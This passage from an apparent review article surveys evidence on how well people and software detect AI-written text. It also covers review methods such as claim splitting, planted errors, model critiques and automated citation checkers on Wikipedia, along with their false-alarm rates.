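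Stack Overflow's ban on AI-written answers openly substituted detecting AI for checking accuracy, since moderators could delete an answer without knowing whether it was wrong. Reviewers can also make this substitution unintentionally. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied a US master's programme that forbids applicants to use AI. Five admissions officers each rated up to 100 essays for quality and estimated how likely it was that AI had written them.

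The officers gave lower marks to essays they believed were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for the applicants' backgrounds and for an automated measure of essay quality. Marks did not clearly differ between essays that GPTZero classified as AI-written and those it did not. The automated measure may have missed faults that the officers noticed, and there were only five officers. Still, the result is what we would expect if suspicions about who wrote a text affected judgments of its quality.

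### How well people can tell

Before ChatGPT, most people could not tell machine-written text from human-written text. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, tested 4,600 people on self-descriptions like those on dating, job and home-rental sites, some from real profiles and others from language models. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50–52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Paying them for accuracy didn't help, and neither did telling them immediately whether they were right.

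Their answers agreed with one another slightly more than chance would predict, so they were not random. The participants relied on a shared set of cues, most of them misleading.

| Feature of the profile | What participants took it to suggest | What it actually suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical or repetitive content | AI | AI |
| Grammatical mistakes | AI | A person |
| Long words or rare word pairs | AI | A person |
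| "I" and "my", or talk of family | A person | Neither |

A rule using only the first row would have been right 58.8% of the time. The researchers also selected AI profiles that matched people's idea of human writing. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people actually wrote.

In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), Loth, Kappes and Pahl tested news fragments from six later models, including GPT-4o. Participants rated each fragment on two sliders, one for whether a person or a machine had written it and one for whether the news was legitimate or fake. Separate sliders matter because a machine can paraphrase a true story and a person can invent one. In 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants, machine and human texts received similar source ratings (p = 0.38), and their authenticity ratings overlapped almost completely.

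This evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so if the judgments followed that proportion, fewer than 50 were about human text, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference. The counts also conflict. According to the paper, each of the 1,054 participants judged at least five fragments, which would make at least 5,270 judgments, more than the reported total.

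Loth and colleagues report that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 fragments and declined after about 30, when participants increasingly called everything fake. A moderator with a long queue might tire in the same way. But at least three-quarters of participants judged 22 fragments or fewer, so the evidence for the decline comes from the minority who kept going.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) got a different result in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, which used 300 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and language models wrote the other half to the same headlines. Five people who often used language models for writing or editing judged every article. Their majority vote was wrong on only one article, which was machine-written but which most of them judged to be human-written.

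| Who judged | Machine articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Four people with little or no such experience, average on the first 60 articles | 57% | about 52% |
| Five frequent users, average on the same 60 | 93% | 3–4% |
| Majority vote of the five, all 300 articles | 99% | 0% |

### Experience, voting and length

Experience explains most of the gap between these results. Russell and colleagues had both groups read the same first 60 articles, and the frequent users of language models did far better, even as individuals. The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the frequent users knew which words the models overused. The inexperienced readers were still almost as confident, at 4.0 on a five-point scale compared with 4.4 for the frequent users.

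The comparison involves only nine people, and the researchers recruited four of the frequent users because their backgrounds resembled that of an early high scorer. It shows that some frequent users are very good at spotting machine-written text, but not how good the average one is. The admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' study did moderately well. Given one AI essay and one human essay, they would have rated the AI essay as more likely to be machine-written about 70% of the time.

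Voting then removed most of the remaining mistakes. Individually, the frequent users were right about 91% of the time across all 300 articles. If five people are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right about 99% of the time. If each is right only 52.5% of the time, like the inexperienced group, the majority would be right only 55% of the time. The vote also made up for one frequent user who caught just 59% of the machine-written articles, and none of the 30 that OpenAI's o1-Pro had written with instructions to avoid the usual signs of AI.

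Longer texts offer more clues, which may be another reason people did worse with online profiles than with articles. However, none of these studies tested the effect of length, and article-length texts did not help inexperienced people.

A panel like this saves a reviewer little time. Russell and colleagues paid each person $2 per article, which came to $15–30 an hour, so each person spent roughly four to eight minutes on an article, including writing an explanation. Together, five people spent 20 to 40 minutes, about as long as Kabir and colleagues needed to label a ChatGPT answer for errors. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that manual detection cannot keep up with the volume on an online forum.

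### How well software can tell

A detector flags texts that score above a chosen threshold. Flagging a human-written text counts as a false alarm, and failing to flag a machine-written one counts as a miss, in either case regardless of whether the text is accurate.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and a free one, RoBERTa, on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages from each of four language models. Their main results overstate the detectors' accuracy because they chose the best threshold for each type of text using the same passages they tested. The table gives their results with the threshold fixed at 0.5. The ranges in the last column run from the model whose text was easiest to detect to the one whose text was hardest.

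| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa missed few machine-written texts only because it flagged nearly every text. The commercial detectors did worse on passages under 50 words. On very short restaurant reviews, for example, Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% of the human-written ones and GPTZero flagged 3.3%.

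Companies that sell detectors advertise false-alarm rates below 1%. Later tests by other researchers mostly support that claim for text written before ChatGPT. In Isley and colleagues' data, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of pre-ChatGPT applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. Each applicant submitted about five essays, so the rate per essay was lower. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues found that neither detector flagged any of 306 research abstracts from 2013–15.

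*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no false alarms from either detector on 200 human texts, though with a sample of that size the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, ran the largest test. Out of 9,687 human texts, Pangram flagged none and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model, flagged one. Each caught 97% of the entirely machine-written texts.

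Researchers test detectors on old texts because they can be confident that people wrote them. Results for recent texts are harder to interpret. Among abstracts from 2023–25, Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero 9%. Pangram flagged 2% of the chemistry abstracts but 27% of those in theology. The style of theological writing cannot easily explain this difference, since the detectors flagged none of the theology abstracts from ten years earlier. Theologians may now use AI more than chemists do, or detectors may recognise it less often in chemistry, but nobody knows how the authors wrote these abstracts.

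The detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had classed as AI and half as human. GPTZero gave a different verdict on 118, including 108 that Pangram had classed as AI and GPTZero classed as human. The comparison cannot show which detector was right, but a site that switched detectors would accuse a different set of authors.

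### Edited text and second-language writers

Detectors have more trouble when a person and a model both worked on a text. Karr and colleagues had a language model rewrite the abstracts to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%.

Karr and colleagues consider this use of a model to be honest editing that detectors unfairly flag. But they told the model to make the prose sound more human and to change at least something, which goes beyond correcting grammar. Although a flag on such an abstract correctly indicates that a model shaped the wording, a journal editor would be wrong to conclude that a model invented the research.

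They then ran the texts through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewords machine-written text to avoid detection. Afterwards, the detectors flagged at most about 4% of the AI versions. Jabarian and Imas had tried a different humanizer, StealthGPT, and found that Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. A detector that works against one humanizer may therefore fail against another. An author who openly uses AI to polish a text can be more likely to get flagged than one who runs a wholly machine-written text through a humanizer.

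Early detectors often mistook second-language writers' work for machine-written text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) includes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written more than half of the English-test essays by non-native speakers, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. The misclassified essays tended to use more predictable words, which these detectors treated as a sign of AI.

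Some free detectors still mistake human writing for machine-written text. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 free detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. One detector flagged none of the manuscripts and another flagged all of them. After professional editors corrected the English in the same manuscripts, the false alarm rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% for one detector, MAGE, and rose from 19.9% to 27.3% for another, LastDE+. The editors had changed the wording but not the content, so wording alone caused these shifts. The study did not test any commercial detectors, and one of the researchers works for the company that edited the manuscripts.

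The evidence on commercial detectors is more reassuring. Isley and colleagues studied applicants to a competitive master's programme and found no higher false-alarm rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test, although these applicants probably write better English than most learners. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector, claims that non-native writers face more false alarms only in texts under 300 words. Many forum answers are shorter than that.

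### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate detector can wrongly flag many texts if most of the texts it checks are human-written. Suppose a site receives 1,000 texts, 150 of them machine-written, and its detector correctly flags 90% of those, or 135. If it also flags 1% of the 850 human-written texts, it will make 8.5 wrong flags on average. If it flags 5% of them, the average rises to 42.5.

| Machine-written share | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
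|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1% | 135 | 8.5 | 6% |
| 15% | 5% | 135 | 42.5 | 24% |
| 2% | 1% | 18 | 9.8 | 35% |
| 2% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 73% |

Jabarian and Imas recommend that an organisation first decide what false-alarm rate it can accept and then set the detector's threshold to match. A site can accept a higher rate if a flag only prompts a second look than if it leads to an account suspension.

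### Deciding what to check and what to delete

Even perfect detection of machine-written text would not show which texts are true. Suppose that, in the first row of the table, 40% of the machine texts and 10% of the human texts contain an error (these rates are invented). The queue then holds 145 faulty texts, 60 written by machines and 85 by people. If the detector catches faulty and sound machine texts equally well, about 55 of the 143.5 texts it flags are faulty.

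If the site deletes everything the detector flags, it removes those 55 faulty texts along with 89 sound ones. If reviewers check the flagged texts instead, they have a chance to find the same 55 faulty texts and can keep the 89 sound ones. A random sample of the same size would contain only about 21 faulty texts. Provenance is therefore useful for triage, which means deciding what to check first.

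Spotting machine-written text helps reviewers find errors only if that text is more likely to be wrong than human writing. Wiki Education's audit could not measure this difference because staff did not check unflagged articles. Better models could narrow the difference.

Detectors also assess who wrote the words, but someone else may have supplied the claims. A researcher might have a model rewrite accurate findings, while a student might put a chatbot's false claim in their own words. A detector that examines only the prose should pass the student's text as human. Desai and colleagues tested the sources of wording and ideas separately. When people had written up a model's story ideas themselves, six leading commercial models identified the ideas as AI-generated in 30% to 98% of cases.

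The argument for deleting flagged texts is strongest when the rules are about who wrote the text, as with an admissions essay, or when a site has so many bad machine texts that it cannot check them. If 90% of the machine texts in the example were faulty, deleting the flagged texts would remove about 122 faulty texts and 21 sound ones. Stack Overflow's moderators believed they were in roughly this position in 2022.

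An author has little chance to contest a detector's score because, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* points out, detectors return a label and a probability without evidence that anyone can check. By contrast, if a reviewer objects that a cited page does not contain a claim, the author can open the page and show that it does. This difference is a good reason for Wikipedia's rule that style alone does not justify sanctions.

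General-purpose models can now explain their verdicts and quote the passages they relied on, which gives an author something to answer. But their explanations can also be wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a person must have written a text because a date in it came before language models. On texts that a model had written from a person's ideas, it correctly attributed the prose to a model 80% of the time overall, but only 35% of the time when it used this argument. A reviewer who accepted the argument because it sounded reasonable would often be approving another confidently stated error.

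Triage may lead reviewers to treat unflagged texts as safe, just as Skitka's students often overlooked events that their computer aid did not alert them to. In the example with invented error rates, 90 of the 145 faulty texts are unflagged, and people wrote 84 of those 90.

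## Which changes to the review process catch more errors?

A detector's flag can help a reviewer decide which text to check first, but the reviewer still has to find the error. Some remedies change how reviewers work, some give them software that looks for errors, and others ask more of the people who submit text. Moderated sites have asked more of submitters and used automated source checkers, but their published accounts do not compare how many errors reviewers miss with and without these measures. The other remedies come from experiments with paid raters, online workers and programmers, or from fields such as airport security.

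### Checking one claim at a time

A reviewer who approves a whole article makes one decision about dozens of statements. If the reviewer instead splits the text into claims and checks each one against its source, a wrong detail can't pass just because the rest of the paragraph is sound.

A reviewer may have to check several facts in one sentence. *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's developers track their work, describes a sample of claims that people with fewer than ten edits had added to English Wikipedia. The first fifty claims had an average of 4.5 parts each. One claim in the sample was that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label when it signed to A&M Records in 1989. A source could confirm the label but not the year, or confirm both but not that Soundgarden was among the first.

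A Wikimedia researcher checked 51 of these claims by hand. The cited source fully supported about 30% of them, partly supported 25% and did not support another 25%. The rest cited pages in other languages or pages that the researcher could not open. The partly supported claims often lacked support for only a minor detail, which a reviewer giving one verdict per article could easily overlook.

Splitting claims too finely causes false alarms. For example, few editors would expect an article about Soundgarden's contract to prove that A&M is a major label. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) also notes that writers sometimes cite a source once at the start of a paragraph and rely on it for the rest. A reviewer who checks each sentence separately might flag the later ones as unsourced.

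Checking claims against sources is also slow. In an experiment described in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave people claims along with relevant Wikipedia passages that software had already found. Participants still took about 2.5 minutes per claim. At that rate, checking an article with 40 cited claims would take an hour and 40 minutes.

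*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) provides indirect evidence that splitting a task into smaller questions helps. On 122 items where an AI model had low confidence, seeing the model's two leading answers helped people when the model was right but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong. People who answered subquestions did not show this pattern, but they also did not see the model's answers, so the benefit may have come from hiding the answers rather than from splitting the task.

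### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

If people tend to accept a machine's answer, a designer can make them think before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave suggestions, and it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

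Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer (which they could then revise), after waiting 30 seconds, or after clicking a button. The table combines these last three designs because their results did not differ significantly.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Designs that prompted thought | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
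| Followed a wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% | – |
| Picked the right ingredient when the suggestion was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The designs that prompted thought more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that participants did slightly worse when the AI was right (roughly 67% compared with 72%).

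A 30-second wait on each post would add 100 minutes to the work of a moderator who handles 200 posts. Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. On average, though, participants found these designs more complex, but their trust in the AI and willingness to use the system were not significantly lower.

Nobody in this experiment reviewed text, but the method could suit a moderator who confirms or overturns an AI system's decisions, since the site can hide the system's recommendation until the moderator has decided. It wouldn't help a referee who receives a manuscript with no machine verdict, because there is no recommendation to hide.

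### Planting known errors

Airport security systems insert fictional images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then show screeners whether they caught each one. The images make targets less rare and give screeners feedback, which reviewers of text seldom get. They also let a supervisor estimate the miss rate.

A site could do the same by adding texts with known errors to its review queue. If a group of reviewers missed 20 of 50 planted errors, their estimated miss rate would be 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 54%. Adding ten such texts for every 100 real ones would increase the workload by 10%. The site would have to make sure it never published the planted texts, which rules out planting errors in live Wikipedia articles.

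The estimate applies only to errors like the planted ones. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. These were more severe on average, and harder for people to find, than bugs that raters had caught in their ordinary work. But the caught bugs are an unusually easy sample because they exclude everything the raters missed, so neither set shows how hard a typical error is to find.

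Researchers have often planted errors in text to measure how well people review it, as Godlee and colleagues did with medical referees. Those experiments did not test whether planting errors regularly keeps reviewers alert. The argument that it does is based on studies of visual search, in which radiologists missed fewer cancers when cancers were common.

### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed, but only if they make different mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 online workers, who could search the web, judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority view, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, raised accuracy to 80.6%.

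Taking the majority answer of five workers instead of one worker's answer raised accuracy by about five percentage points. If five people were each right 75% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that many workers misjudged the same sentences, as we would expect if some facts are hard for everyone to check. A second reviewer who knows the subject or can open a source that the first could not might improve accuracy more.

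Giving every reviewer the same assistance could make their mistakes more alike. In a small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people given the same AI-written critique gave ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original conference ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. With so few ratings, the difference could be due to chance, but an editor who saw four similar scores might take them for four independent opinions.

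### Models that write critiques

A reviewer can get a list of possible faults from a language model instead of from another person. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using summaries that answered a question about a long passage. Some summaries contained a deliberate fault that was hard to detect. Reviewers who saw eight critiques from a model found the intended fault 45% of the time, compared with 27% for reviewers without help.

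The help took little extra time. About the same share of reviewers' criticisms were valid with help (71%) as without it (73%). But reviewers with help made more criticisms, so they also made more invalid ones. The published averages imply about 39 invalid criticisms per 100 summaries with help and 23 without.

McAleese and colleagues later trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to find bugs in code. It caught many more of the planted bugs than the paid reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. The researchers thought the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they did not know some programming libraries.

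CriticGPT also invented bugs. When it wrote longer critiques, it found more real problems but also invented more. The critiques that reviewers edited were about as thorough as the model's own and contained fewer invented problems, but still more than reviewers produced by themselves. The code samples were short, so the experiment does not show how well this works on a large program.

The researchers also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When the model flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second rater without critiques rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers the model had flagged, so the difference does not show that the critic is about four times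 as effective as a second person. In the other 76% of flagged cases, the reviewer spent time on a critique that did not change the rating much.

### Explanations compared with evidence

Unlike a critique, which points to possible faults, an explanation argues for a verdict. Si and colleagues compared explanations with source passages as aids for judging claims, using 80 online workers who each judged 20 claims. Half the claims were true, and all came from a game in which people wrote claims to fool other players. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

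| What workers saw | All claims | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | – | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | – | 87% | 43% |

The table gives the share of judgments that were correct. Explanations and passages improved accuracy about equally, but workers needed only one minute per claim with an explanation. When the explanation was wrong, workers did worse than people with no help. Having ChatGPT argue both sides raised accuracy on those claims by 21 percentage points but lowered it by 14 points on the claims ChatGPT got right.

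If the figures in the table stayed the same, workers would be more accurate on average with explanations than with passages once the model was right more than about 70% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, workers would be right about 84% of the time with explanations and 78% with passages. Current models are much better than GPT-3.5, so a site could reasonably choose explanations to save time, but its reviewers would still be likely to miss the errors that the model missed.

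Better models might also make wrong explanations harder to reject. Workers who overruled a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. One explanation labeled a claim about a burial false but included facts that supported the claim. If newer models contradict themselves less, reviewers will have that clue less often.

Jain and colleagues tested ten versions of a newer assistant that broke a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. Each version showed people different parts of this work. Verdicts and confidence scores led people to rely too much on the assistant. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

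The researchers also used the assistant to decide which sentences people should rate. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and measured how often it gave the same verdict. People then rated only the 280 sentences on which it was least consistent. The assistant was correct on 60.5% of these, while the majority view of people working without help was correct on 71.3%. Using people's verdicts for these sentences raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% for the assistant alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people could see the evidence the assistant had found.

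Nobody rechecked the other 1,638 sentences. The published figures imply that the assistant's verdict was wrong on about 125 of them, so sending only the uncertain cases to people misses the errors a checker makes with confidence. The benefit of showing evidence also disappeared as workers gained practice, and the versions that showed more of the assistant's opinion began to make them less accurate. A moderator with years of experience may therefore gain less than these workers did at first.

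### Automated source checkers

Software can also compare a citation with its source, though some programs check only whether the source exists. *CiteCheck* (2026) presents one that compares a reference's details with the published record. The program correctly classified 88.9% of its test citations, some of which the researchers had altered or invented. Such a program could catch the invented references that passed review at NeurIPS, but it would approve a citation to a real book that does not contain the claim attributed to it.

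Wikipedia has needed to check whether citations support the text for years. In 2022 Meta described a model that scanned citations and sent the most doubtful ones to human editors. *Source Verification AI Assistant* (Phlsph7, 2023) offered editors a script that looks for supporting sentences in a source and quotes them. The need has probably grown. Lebleu said in an interview, reported in IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*, that invented references had become much rarer, while citations that do not support the text were "extremely commonplace".

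A Wikipedia editor known as Alaexis maintains a newer tool. When an editor clicks on a citation, the tool downloads the source and uses a language model to check whether it supports the claim. Alaexis reports in *AI Source Verification* that the tool detects about 70% of unsupported citations and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of good ones. About one in every 20 to 50 references checked has a real problem.

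The table applies those rates to 1,000 citations, using 15% as the false-alarm rate. The last row uses the share of unsupported claims in Wikimedia's sample of new editors.

| Unsupported citations | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 | 6 | 147 | 9% |
| 5% | 35 | 15 | about 143 | 20% |
| 25% | 175 | 75 | about 113 | 61% |

On ordinary articles, an editor using the tool would check about four to ten good citations for every bad one. That may still be quicker than checking all 1,000 citations, but an editor who sees so many false alarms may start to dismiss correct warnings too. The tool would be more useful on new editors' contributions.

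These rates come from the tool's author, not an independent test. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Identify cases where reference does not support published claim*, Alaexis mentions a set of about 100 checks and calls the 70% figure "specificity". That term normally means the share of good citations that a checker passes, so the tool would wrongly flag 30% of them. The description on the tool's own page is probably correct, but someone should repeat the test on a larger sample.

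The software also cannot retrieve many sources. Of 292 recent edits that a Wikimedia researcher processed, only 192 led to a web page that the software could download. Some of the other edits cited books without a link, and some websites blocked the request. An editor can paste in the text of a paywalled or printed source, but obtaining that text is already much of the work.

### How a checker makes confident errors

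A source checker built on a language model can produce wrong verdicts that read as fluently as right ones. Lebleu said there was "no guarantee" that the Wikipedia tool would be right every time.

Some wrong verdicts occur because the model receives incomplete text. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, in early 2026 Alaexis's tool passed on only the first 12,000 characters of a source. If the supporting passage came later, the model could correctly find no support in the text it received, and a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the full source had none. In a test of another model on 37 claims, two good citations failed because the downloaded text had lost its dates. The model also flagged a citation because the source did not confirm that the singer Sabrina Carpenter is American.

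A quotation from the source makes a verdict easier to check, but models can misquote. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) therefore compared every quotation that its tools reported with the original. The paper also cites van Dort and Heuss, who found that whether a model attaches a citation is separate from whether its statement came from the cited passage, so a reference in a checker's report does not prove that the checker relied on it.

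A reviewer needs enough evidence to catch such mistakes. When the checker marks a claim as supported, it should show the exact passage and the sentences around it, since a fragment can mislead, as the selected quotations did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. It should also show which parts of the claim the passage covers. Ordinary text search can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source without using another model.

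A verdict of "not supported" needs different evidence, because no single passage can show that the source lacks support for a claim. The checker should report how much of the source it read, whether any part failed to load, and which passages came closest to supporting the claim. If it could not open the source, it should report that and give no verdict.

The experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Buçinca and colleagues suggest showing reviewers this evidence first and the verdict only after they have decided. Nobody has tested that combination on Wikipedia editors. A confidence score is a poor substitute for the evidence. Such scores encouraged over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' experiment, and randomly placed expressions of doubt did not help Kim and colleagues' participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

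### Asking authors for quotations

Wiki Education asks participants to quote the paragraph behind each claim in a flagged text, so the reviewer only has to compare two short passages instead of searching a whole book. An author who has read the source can find that paragraph much faster than a reviewer who hasn't.

This remedy has been used on real Wikipedia contributions. Wiki Education reports that in an end-of-term survey, 87% of the instructors who had received alerts about flagged text called them somewhat or very useful. The survey measures satisfaction with the alerts, and the organisation gives no figures for how many authors could supply their quotations or how many errors the request exposed.

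Authors can also ask a chatbot for the quotations. If reviewers treat quotations as proof of effort, the rule will fail as the tailored cover letters in Narayanan's collection did. The rule can still work if someone checks that each quotation appears in the source and supports the claim, because a chatbot cannot change the published text.

### Limits, sanctions and honest newcomers

Submission caps, such as arXiv's limit of two papers a month, give reviewers more time for each submission but do not help them find its errors. Sanctions may make authors check their own work. Lechowicz writes in *Checking Citations Against Authoritative Sources in the AI Era* that arXiv's penalties prompted him to finish and publish a program that checks bibliographies. This is one programmer's account, so it does not show how many authors respond this way.

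All of these rules also burden honest newcomers. An experienced contributor knows how to cite a source and probably has access to a library, but a newcomer may have already returned the book where they found a true fact, or may not know that Wikipedia requires the cited source to contain the whole claim. The Wikimedia researcher thought most of the partly supported claims in the sample were probably true.

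Exempting new editors from a rule would remove much of its benefit, because they cause a large share of the problem. Lebleu said that most submissions identified as AI-generated come from new editors, and about a quarter of the new editors' claims in Wikimedia's sample had no support in the cited source. Instead of exempting newcomers, a site can give them a chance to fix the citation before punishing them.

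Wikimedia's staff have considered showing the results of automated checks to newcomers as they edit, or only to the experienced editors who patrol recent changes. Showing them to newcomers would save patrollers' time, but newcomers are less able to recognise a false alarm. If a checker wrongly flags 15% of good citations and these mistakes are independent, a newcomer who adds ten good citations has about an 80% chance of receiving at least one false alarm. Some newcomers who receive one may give up or delete a correct sentence.

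### Random audits

In a random audit, a site picks some approved items by chance and checks them in depth. If it checks 100 and finds errors in 8, its best estimate is that 8% of all approved items contain errors, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%. If the site approved 5,000 items in that period, about 400 probably contain errors, but the number could plausibly be from 200 to 750.

If each check takes 25 minutes, as Kabir and colleagues' labelling did, the 100-item audit takes about 42 hours. Checking 400 items and finding 32 errors would narrow the confidence interval to about 6% to 11%, but would take four times as long.

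The audit directly corrects only the eight errors it finds, but it may prevent others if authors know about it and face consequences. Suppose a site audits 5% of approved items and always finds the error in a faulty one. Someone with one faulty item has a 5% chance of being caught, while someone with 20 has a 64% chance of being caught at least once. Random audits therefore put less pressure on an honest newcomer than a rule that applies to every submission, but this deterrence argument still needs testing.

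Auditors miss errors too. If they catch only 80% of the faulty items and find faults in 8% of the items they check, about 10% of those items are faulty. They should also choose items at random, unlike Wiki Education's staff, who audited only flagged articles.

The 8% is the share of approved items that were faulty, not the share of faulty items that reviewers missed. To calculate that miss rate, the site also has to audit the items its reviewers rejected. Suppose they approved 800 of 1,000 submissions and rejected 200, and auditors find that 8% of the approved items and 60% of the rejected ones were faulty. The reviewers then missed about 64 faulty items and caught about 120, so their miss rate is about 35%. They also rejected about 80 of the 816 sound items, a false-alarm rate of about 10%. A site that ran the same audits before and after adopting a remedy could see whether its reviewers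 had become better at finding errors or had just started to reject more.
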